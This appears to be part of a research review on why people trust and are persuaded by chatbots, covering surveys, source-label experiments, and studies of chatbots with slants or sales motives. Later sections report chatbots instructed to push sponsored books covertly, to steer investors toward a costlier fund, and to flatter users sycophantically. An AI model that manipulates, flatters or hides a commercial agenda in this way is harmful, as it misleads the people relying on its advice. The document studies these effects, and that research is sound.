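### A chatbot compared with a scientist

Two online experiments in Germany compared a chatbot with a human who had more authority than a fellow participant. People imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a program called ChatAI answered questions about the risks.

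In the first experiment, in October 2023, the researchers warned half of 508 participants that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its answers. Warned participants found ChatAI slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources, but excluding those participants didn't change the results much.

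This warning was about data quality and did not suggest that anyone could profit from the answers. People who ignored it might still have reacted if told that a sunscreen manufacturer ran ChatAI.

In the second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information, attributed to either ChatAI or a scientist called "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". People found the scientist more objective. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might suspect a scientist of having personal opinions. People also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 compared with 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96).

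Differences in how objective the sources seemed statistically accounted for all of the scientist's advantage in credibility and more than half of the advantage in trustworthiness. This supports the disinterest view's claim that people believe impartial sources, but not its claim that they find machines more impartial than humans. However, few Germans have much reason to suspect the motives of a professor who answers questions about sunscreen. Comparing the chatbot with a professor paid by a sunscreen manufacturer would have been a fairer test of whether its apparent lack of motive helps it.

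In the experiment, text that appeared gradually, as in a live chat, also seemed more objective than the same text shown all at once, whether it came from ChatAI or the scientist. The researchers suggest that people may assume a quick reply leaves less time to make up something misleading. That may be a sensible way to judge a person, but an LLM can give a slanted answer as quickly as an impartial one.

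### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, regularly surveys people around the world about AI. According to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55 percent of people trust AI chatbots, but only about 34 percent trust AI companies. If people see a chatbot as separate from the company that trained it, they could distrust the company's motives and still take the chatbot's advice at face value.

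Part of this gap may come from how the questions were worded. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that people were asked how much they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but how much they trusted companies to do what is right. A customer might trust her bank to look after her savings but doubt that it does what is right for everyone else. However, the gap appeared in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people each.

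Other explanations don't involve perceived disinterest. A user may have had dozens of helpful conversations with a chatbot but know its maker only from news about lawsuits and layoffs. People can also trust an adviser with their interests even if they think it has a stake. Family doctors, who earn money by treating patients, were among the few whom people trusted more than chatbots.

Americans' doubts about AI companies have hardly changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Detailed figures from the survey (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Meanwhile, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026.

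About half of Americans don't use chatbots, and much of the distrust of chatbot makers could be theirs, so users may not share it. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a group that campaigns against what it sees as political bias in technology, quotes a summary of interviews that the research center CNTI held in October 2025. The chatbot users in those interviews generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. This fits the idea that people turn to chatbots to get away from sources they consider partisan, but interviews can't show how common the attitude is.

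### More accurate than unbiased

Surveys that ask about accuracy and bias separately can help distinguish perceived competence from perceived disinterest. YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how much they trusted AI to do four things. The table combines "a great deal" with "a fair amount", and "not much" with "not at all".

| Trust AI to... | Trust (%) | Don't trust (%) | Not sure (%) |
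|---|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47 | 45 | 8 |
| Create original ideas | 38 | 52 | 11 |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32 | 56 | 12 |
| Make ethical decisions | 23 | 64 | 13 |

Americans were more willing to trust AI to be accurate than to be unbiased. The machine heuristic combines the two beliefs, but many people evidently hold one without the other. Competence therefore seems to be the more common reason for believing a chatbot, at least among people who have thought about it. However, the word "decisions" may have made people think of software that screens job applicants rather than a chatbot that answers questions.

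Opinion was more evenly split in June 2025, when Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* asked 1,000 American adults whether they would describe systems such as ChatGPT as a "neutral" tool. About 35 percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 26 percent were unsure. But the full "yes" answer included the statement that everything depends on how people use the tool, so someone could choose it and still expect a retailer to use the tool to sell more expensive laptops.

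### Seeing a political slant

People seem quite able to see a slant when asked to look for one. In research described in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall and two colleagues collected LLMs' answers to contested questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked which way, if any, each one leaned.

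In the late summer of 2025, Americans on average saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Google's Gemini. They rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-wing, even though Musk has often complained about "woke" AI. Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher ratings for quality to answers that people had judged unslanted. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their answers look neutral. The result may overstate how much people value neutrality, though, because readers are less likely to notice a slant they share. Some Democrats, for example, may have liked a left-leaning answer and called it balanced.

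Which models seem slanted can depend on the date and the measure. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people. They defined a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping that approval balanced. By this measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, and Grok's did not. Hall's participants had seen Gemini as neutral and Grok as the furthest left. The companies may have changed their models, or the two methods may measure different things. Either way, a user who learned in 2025 which chatbot was neutral might now be wrong.

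News coverage may also be making people more aware of chatbots' political slants. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. A poll of 2,585 people in June 2026, reported in The Center Square's *Poll*, found that 57 percent of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. That question doesn't separate people who expect slanted answers from people who expect mistakes.

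Party differences also depend on the question. Republicans see more slant in the answers, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 percent of Democrats doubted that the companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. There had been no meaningful gap two years earlier. Members of both parties may therefore doubt that a chatbot is impartial, Republicans because of its training and Democrats because of its owners, but only the Democrats' suspicion is clearly about an agenda.

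### How agreement lowers suspicion

Chatbots often slant toward what their users already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version were more convinced they had been in the right, and less willing to apologize or make amends.

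People who talked to the agreeable version also trusted it more. They rated its moral qualities, such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, 9 percent higher than people who talked to the disapproving version rated theirs. In written comments, some called the agreeable version "objective" and "fair", although it had instructions to take their side.

But users of the disapproving version praised its objectivity about as often, so flattery apparently didn't make the chatbot seem more objective. People called it objective when it was heavily slanted in either direction. Cheng and colleagues point out that users often expect AI to be neutral, and these comments suggest that a single conversation does little to correct that expectation. Each person talked to only one version, so nobody could see that the same model would have given the opposite verdict under different instructions.

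Agreement may reduce suspicion more directly. In the donation experiment, people who thought their adviser had agreed with them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. The correlation was −0.41 for the LLM and −0.40 for human advisers, so the link doesn't seem specific to machines. But the LLM affirmed people's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans. If agreement lowers suspicion equally for both, a chatbot will still arouse less suspicion because it agrees more often.

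Causation could also run the other way, since people who already trust an adviser may remember it as more agreeable. And people have some reason not to feel manipulated when an adviser endorses a plan they already had, because the adviser hasn't changed it. This reasoning fails if the agreement serves an agenda, as when a retailer's chatbot praises a shopper for choosing the expensive laptop.

People's own accounts suggest that this kind of agreement is common. In CIP's surveys, 44.5 percent of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8 percent felt less certain. If people had brought the AI many mistaken beliefs and it had corrected them impartially, more people should have come away with doubts, though some may have become more certain because the AI gave them good evidence.

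### Differences by topic and over time

People seem to trust AI more on some subjects than on others. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations: an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted other people less chose AI more often. This fits the idea that distrust of humans makes people trust chatbots more, but the sample was small, and students may have chosen AI for factual questions simply because it can answer more of them.

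In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 73 percent of Americans said that AI tools shouldn't be allowed to recommend how people vote, and only 8 percent said that they should, but 59 percent had used AI for product recommendations or would consider it. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, since people may oppose political advice from an AI even if they think it is impartial. Still, many people seem more guarded about politics than about shopping, even though the business running a chatbot has a more obvious way to profit from shopping advice.

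Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026, could make that profit motive harder to overlook. Search Engine Journal reports an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults about the plans for these ads. About 63 percent agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24 percent disagreed. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, but the answers suggest that many considered chatbots without ads less compromised. Others were already suspicious. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, describes widespread speculation among users that ChatGPT's answers contained paid placements.

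General trust in AI is falling in the United States. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost trust there over the past year. YouGov reports that Americans' trust in AI for information and recommendations is low and declining. Outside the English-speaking world, Morning Consult found that trust was high and mostly rising, which may be why CIP's global figures are so much better than the American ones.

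None of these trends measures perceived disinterest, however. People can lose trust in AI because they fear for their jobs or privacy, which Morning Consult lists among their main concerns, and still think a chatbot's advice is impartial. Verasight's question about neutrality was asked in only one survey, so it can't show a change. Given the ads, the publicity about political slant and the general decline in trust, the belief that chatbots are disinterested is probably weakening in the United States, but it could easily be growing in countries where trust in AI is rising. Researchers could use this difference to test whether the belief explains persuasion. If the same chatbot, making the same arguments, is as persuasive in countries where most people think it is slanted as in countries where most people don't, its apparent lack of an agenda can't be the main reason it persuades.

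## Does the same text persuade more when it is attributed to a machine?

If people believe chatbots because machines seem to have no agenda, the same words should be more persuasive when people think a machine wrote them. Label experiments test this by using the same message, or the same system to write it, and changing only what people are told about the source. Researchers have to assign the labels at random, because when people guess the source themselves, as in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, their guesses can depend on how the conversation went.

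Six recent experiments assigned the label at random, and a machine label did not make people easier to persuade in any of them. In three, an LLM tried to talk people out of false or poorly supported beliefs: *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), *Artificial Influence?* (Natasha Goel and colleagues, 2025) and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) and *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used written messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label on a chatbot that argued for government policies.

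The table compares them. The samples include control groups and people in other conditions, and the points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Sample | Topic | Supposed source | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | Four little-discussed policies | "Expert AI model", "policy expert" or no author | None detected; opinion moved 9.74 points on average |
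| Spearing and colleagues | 1,223 people in two experiments | Trickle-down economics | ChatGPT or a human author | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 British adults | 60 policies | AI label or no label | None detected; 13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without |
| Boissin and colleagues | 955 people | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | AI or "expert" | None detected |
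| Goel and colleagues | 1,690 Americans | False or unsupported beliefs | ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow survey taker | The expert did better than the survey taker; ChatGPT did not |
| Ballot and colleagues | 554 Americans and Britons | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | AI or a human | Belief fell 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with the human one |

### Experiments with written messages and an AI label

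Gallegos and colleagues gave each participant an AI-written message about one policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, after correcting its factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an AI model wrote the message and others that a human did, describing both as experts trained in US policy. The remaining participants saw no author label. About 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

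Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The human label could therefore have had a modest advantage, but any advantage for the AI label is likely to be small, since even 0.80 points is only about a twelfth of the messages' average effect. Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

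However, Gallegos and colleagues picked policies that weren't polarizing so that people would be open to persuasion, and this may have reduced any advantage of attributing the text to a machine. Few readers have much reason to suspect a policy expert of an agenda on geoengineering, so a machine's apparent lack of one should have made little difference.

A more partisan topic produced a similar result. Spearing and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They attributed it to either ChatGPT or "Alex Kennedy". Readers of both versions agreed with the article's claims more than a control group that read about a retired radio host, and the byline made no significant difference.

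The first of their two experiments had only about 100 people in each group. A comparison that small reliably detects only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed one of 0.3, the size of Ballot's. But another result also suggests that beliefs about AI mattered little. Some readers first saw a passage explaining that AI systems can be biased and invent things. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

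Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was much larger but tested something different. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and some people saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and they found no meaningful difference in how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

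However, 98 to 99 percent of people in every group said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore tested whether a label made a difference to people who already knew they were talking to a machine. It can't show whether the same arguments would have worked better coming from a human. People are less sure who produced a written text. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39 percent of readers thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

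### An AI or an expert

Boissin and colleagues had reason to expect that people would find an argument more persuasive if they thought it came from a machine, since an LLM belongs to no party and conceding to one is less embarrassing than conceding to a person. They had GPT-4o argue with people for two rounds about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Some people thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the LLM wrote in a more humanlike style.

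Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. One of the researchers concludes in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that people were responding to the content, and that many earlier corrections failed because they were incomplete or too generic.

The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the data. It favored a model without the label and the style by about 518,000 to one. That ratio reflects six terms that the simpler model left out together: the label, the style, and all their interactions with each other and with the type of belief. If all six contributed equally, the odds against each would be about nine to one, which is still decent evidence that the label made no difference, provided that people believed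 the label.

It isn't clear how many people in the expert group believed the expert was human, because the researchers never said so. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the group showed that they thought so, 21 percent suspected an AI, and 34 percent wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but excluding them can introduce bias, since the conversation may have affected who became suspicious. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5 percent compared with 42.7), but the result held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

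### An expert or a stranger who disagrees

Goel and colleagues had people with at least one false or unsupported belief discuss it with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Depending on their group, participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey taker who disagreed with them. Across all three groups, 29 percent switched to the accurate version of the belief. Compared with the survey-taker label, the expert label reduced certainty more, but the ChatGPT label did not.

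This result is hard to explain if people believe machines because they seem disinterested. ChatGPT should have seemed both more disinterested and more knowledgeable than a stranger who disagrees with you, but it had no significant advantage. Perhaps people warmed to a fellow participant, or had a lower opinion of ChatGPT than researchers assume.

The researchers also tested whether the ChatGPT label worked better on people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable, and found no sign that it did. If either belief drove the persuasion, people who held it more strongly should have changed their minds more. But tests like this often miss real differences. The same experiment found no sign that the expert persuaded people who distrust intellectuals less than others, though it would be surprising if there were no difference. People who trusted AI more did change their minds more in the conspiracy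 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand.

In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article about the experiment, Goel (2025) suggests that the strength of the content may matter more than who people think is delivering it. That seems right about ChatGPT but less clearly right about experts, since the expert label did have some added effect when the instructions were identical. Goel also notes that if people prefer human experts, anyone who wants to persuade with AI has a reason to falsely present it as a human expert.

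### A human advantage on COVID-19

Ballot and colleagues found the largest difference between labels, in the opposite direction from their prediction. They recruited people with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a related conspiracy theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic LLM. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the LLM about the fire department.

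Belief fell by an average of 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with the human label, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. The drop was about the same for all three human occupations. With the human label, 18 percent of people went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with 12 percent with the AI label, but that difference could be due to chance.

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to provoke less resistance, but people found it slightly more threatening, both to their freedom to decide for themselves and to their self-image. They also found it clearly less neutral. Neutrality was the average of four ratings, including whether the other party's position came from an objective analysis and whether bias had influenced its reasoning.

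On a seven-point scale, people rated the supposed human 0.68 points more neutral than the AI. Each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a 5.65-point larger fall in belief. Multiplying the two gives about 3.9 points, or two thirds of the difference in belief change between the labels. Neither kind of threat made a clear contribution in the same analysis.

If perceived neutrality caused the larger fall in belief, this is some of the best evidence that people are more easily persuaded by a source that seems disinterested. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, when they had already reported how much they still believed the theory. Someone who has just accepted that vaccines don't contain microchips will probably call whoever convinced them objective, while someone who still believes they do may call the same arguments biased. Persuasion would then be raising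 the neutrality ratings, and the calculation would give much the same result. Asking about neutrality after people learn whom they are supposedly talking to, but before the first message, would help settle which came first.

### The people who saw through the label

Ballot and colleagues also excluded and replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human-label group. They had no such reason to exclude anyone from the AI-label group, so it still included similarly skeptical people. If skeptical people are harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would make the human label seem more persuasive than it was.

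If the 87 excluded participants had stayed in and lowered their belief by as much as the average person in the AI-label group, the human label's advantage would have shrunk from 5.9 points to about 4. If their belief hadn't changed at all, the advantage would have shrunk to less than 2. It would have disappeared only if their belief in the theory had risen by about 5 points. Exclusion alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but it could explain a good part of it.

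The excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief. They differed in gender, and the human advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for that. But none of these characteristics measures gullibility, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the people who were easiest to fool. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues shows a small hint of the same problem. The human label's lead grew from 1.04 points to 1.82 when they excluded everyone who disbelieved the label, 57 people in the human-label group and 29 in the AI-label group.

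The two groups in the COVID-19 experiment also differed in more than a name. To make the deception convincing, the researchers added artificial delays and gave the supposed humans elaborate backstories, such as being a journalist training to discuss complicated topics. Such a backstory gives a harmless reason for a stranger to want to talk about vaccines. The AI was given no reason, so people may have imagined one. The researchers wonder whether the AI seemed unusually biased or the three supposed humans seemed unusually neutral.

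### Why the conspiracy experiments disagree

Boissin's and Ballot's teams used very similar methods but got different results. Ballot's team suggests that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake, and that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have made them more suspicious of chatbots over time. The decline in Americans' trust in AI fits the second explanation. But neither experiment varied the topic or the date, so both explanations are guesses. People who already distrust vaccine makers and health agencies may also extend that distrust to AI companies.

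Another possible explanation is that fewer people believed the label in the earlier experiment. Suppose a human is about 6 points more persuasive than an AI, but only to people who think they are talking to a human. If 45 percent of the expert group thought so, the difference between the groups would be 2.7 points. If two thirds did, which was the share among those who wrote enough to show what they believed, the difference would be 4 points.

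Boissin and colleagues estimated the difference between their two types of belief to within about 2.4 points, and the margin for the label was probably similar. They would probably have detected a 4-point difference, but could easily have missed one of 2.7 points. The two experiments may therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, and neither offers evidence that text persuades more when it is attributed to a machine.

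### What changing a label can show

A label changes several beliefs at once. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a message may think it less biased than a human's, but also less competent or colder. Suppose that these three beliefs are the only ones that matter and that their effects simply add up. The machine's advantage in persuasion is then

*d* × Δ*D* + *c* × Δ*C* + *w* × Δ*W*

Here Δ*D*, Δ*C* and Δ*W* are how much more disinterested, competent and warm the source seems when people think it is a machine, and *d*, *c* and *w* are how many points of persuasion a one-unit increase in each adds.

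If the machine seems 1 unit more disinterested, half a unit less competent and 1 unit colder, and *d* is 4, *c* is 6 and *w* is 1, its advantage is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The experiment would detect no effect of the label, even though perceived disinterest added 4 points. It would get the same result if people ignored the source. A comparison between an AI and an expert is especially likely to hide the effect of perceived disinterest in this way, because the word "expert" implies competence.

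The formula also separates the claim that machines seem more disinterested than people (Δ*D* is above zero) from the claim that seeming disinterested persuades (*d* is above zero). Perceived disinterest gives a machine an advantage only if both are true. In the COVID-19 experiment, Δ*D* was −0.68, because people found the AI less neutral. If the ratings of neutrality can be taken at face value, *d* was about 5.65. The result therefore counts against a machine advantage but supports the idea that perceived neutrality matters. Similarly, people in the German experiment about sunscreen found a professor both more objective and more credible than a chatbot.

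In some comparisons, machines do seem more neutral. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* (2025) reports four studies in which 2,061 people received messages that contradicted their opinions on potentially polarizing issues. When the messages supposedly came from an AI, people thought them less biased and less intended to persuade, and were more receptive to them. We would expect this if people suspect human opponents of taking sides.

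But people also found the AI more informative, so part of the effect may have come from its apparent competence. People can also be receptive to a message without being convinced by it.

Despite these limits, label experiments show that an LLM can persuade people who don't think they are dealing with a machine. Most of what makes its arguments persuasive doesn't depend on the label. Belief fell among people who thought they were talking to an expert, a journalist or a fellow survey taker, and in the COVID-19 experiment it fell further among them than among people who knew they were talking to an LLM.

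An LLM's text may seem disinterested even when it is attributed to a person, because readers may get that impression from the writing itself. LLMs usually stay calm, concede reasonable points and don't gloat. A reader might assume that a supposed journalist who writes this way has no agenda. Changing the label leaves these cues in place, so it can't show how much they contribute to persuasion.

None of the supposed humans had much to gain, either, so these experiments can't show how a chatbot compares with a salesman. A better test would attribute the same recommendation to a chatbot, a salesman on commission and a neighbor. If the chatbot and the neighbor were equally persuasive and the salesman much less so, that would suggest that having nothing to gain makes a source much more persuasive and that being a machine adds nothing further.

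Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether knowing the machine's purpose matters. A third group saw both the AI label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions, and their views moved only about half as far as those of people who saw the label alone.

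## What happens when a chatbot has a motive, hidden or revealed

If people believe a chatbot partly because they think it has nothing to gain, they should believe it less when they learn it has a motive. Most label experiments couldn't test this because they didn't vary the source's motive. Other researchers have given chatbots a slant or a sales target and told some people about it, or have told some people that a chatbot was slanted. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party made it 28 percent less persuasive. Disclosing a commercial motive has usually made less difference, or none that researchers could detect.

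### A warning that ChatGPT favors the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. People rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

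Just before the conversation, a control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read an undirected warning that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral, with no mention of which way they lean. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other side of politics, which might bias it against views like theirs. For Republicans this material was mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and for Democrats it was cable news, X and conservative websites.

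The fourth group read a stronger version of the partisan warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of this was true, so a critic could truthfully portray OpenAI as an opponent of either party.

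Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning, and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The milder warning cut persuasion by 23 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 35) and the stronger one by 28 percent (16 to 40). The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent.

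The undirected warning made almost no difference. People who read it ended up agreeing with the mistaken belief 0.03 points more than the control group, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 17 percent of ChatGPT's persuasiveness. A blunter warning might have had more effect, because this one was partly reassuring. It said that the training data were diverse, the systems were designed to be balanced and companies worked to reduce bias, before advising people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

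The milder partisan warning described source bias and didn't mention anyone's aims. The stronger one also mentioned Altman's donations, which hint at an agenda, but it cut persuasion only slightly further, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is slanted against them, but not that they care whether anyone wanted the slant.

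Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept 72 percent of its effect. People may depend on its apparent neutrality more than this suggests, because not everyone took the warning in. Between 76 and 80 percent of participants could say afterward which bias, if any, they had read about. If the stronger warning affected only the 78 percent or so who remembered it, it cut persuasion among them by about 36 percent. Some people in the control group, Republicans more often than Democrats, also already thought ChatGPT was biased against their party. Still, a belief that ChatGPT was impartial probably doesn't explain most of its influence in this experiment.

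### How the warned participants resisted

People who distrust a source might stop paying attention, dismiss whatever it says, or argue with it. To find out which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had an LLM compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative and, in a separate round, which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The disinterest view predicts this result, since people should counterargue more when they suspect a motive.

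After the stronger warning, people were also less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy. Their general trust in chatbots fell too, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

People who were warned that ChatGPT was biased didn't adjust for the supposed bias very sensibly, however. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left and then sees it argue against rent control, the argument should be more convincing than usual, because it runs against ChatGPT's supposed bias. A criminal's argument for tougher policing is convincing for the same reason. Yet the warnings still made ChatGPT less persuasive after the researchers accounted for whether people's mistaken beliefs matched their party's position. Many people seem to have taken the warning as a reason to resist ChatGPT in general,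 rather than to doubt particular claims. Because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, their resistance left them further from that consensus.

### Books promoted by a chatbot

A chatbot with a commercial motive is more like the laptop salesman on commission. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

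Some people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading LLMs. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, or tried to persuade people to choose them. The table shows how many people picked a sponsored book and their average detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

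| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The neutral chatbot did only slightly better than the search engine, so talking to a chatbot made little difference on its own. The persuasive chatbot's rate was nearly three times the search engine's. Only 22 percent of its users reported any bias, although those who did could usually tell which books it had promoted.

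The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but they also undersold other books by attaching warnings and caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had undersold the alternatives. The chatbot chose its tactics during each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the lukewarm descriptions caused the choice. But underselling would explain why so few people noticed, because a dull description makes a book seem dull without sounding like a sales pitch, as gushing praise can.

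The chatbots that tried to avoid notice used these tactics less and were about 20 points less persuasive. They still beat the neutral chatbot by 14 points, and only 15 percent of their users reported any bias. A business that hides its motive therefore gives up some sales but can keep a good part of its influence.

Revealing the motive had surprisingly little effect. One group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those. More than half still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than with the unlabeled chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 12.5. Salvi and colleagues collected the data for this group about two weeks after the data for the unlabeled chatbot, so the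 two groups may have differed in other ways.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third in every group kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, equal to about one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group it fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

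The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only displayed the sponsored books first. That chatbot described every book neutrally and barely affected what people chose, so they had little reason to regret their choice. They may have objected to the motive itself, or to learning that they had been in an experiment about manipulation. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as those who hadn't, which suggests that the labels lacked information they later wished they'd had.

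### A bank that profits from the choice

Steering someone from one good book to another does them little harm. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an experiment in which the choice had a right answer. Investors decided how much to put into a fictional index fund, then chose between two providers with different fees. For almost any amount invested, one provider left the investor with more money however the market performed. Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better provider.

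Other investors first consulted an adviser that had been randomly assigned a provider to promote. Some used a neutrally described chatbot. Others learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. A third group chatted with a human who they knew would receive a bonus on the same terms.

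| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it (%) | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Ordinary person with a bonus | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Financial adviser with a bonus | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

The bank's chatbot was as influential as the neutral one, although the researchers had expected the bank's interest to make investors more skeptical. The data rule out a drop in influence of more than about 7 points, or 10 after adjusting for differences between the groups. The groups took part on different days, so the comparison could be somewhat off.

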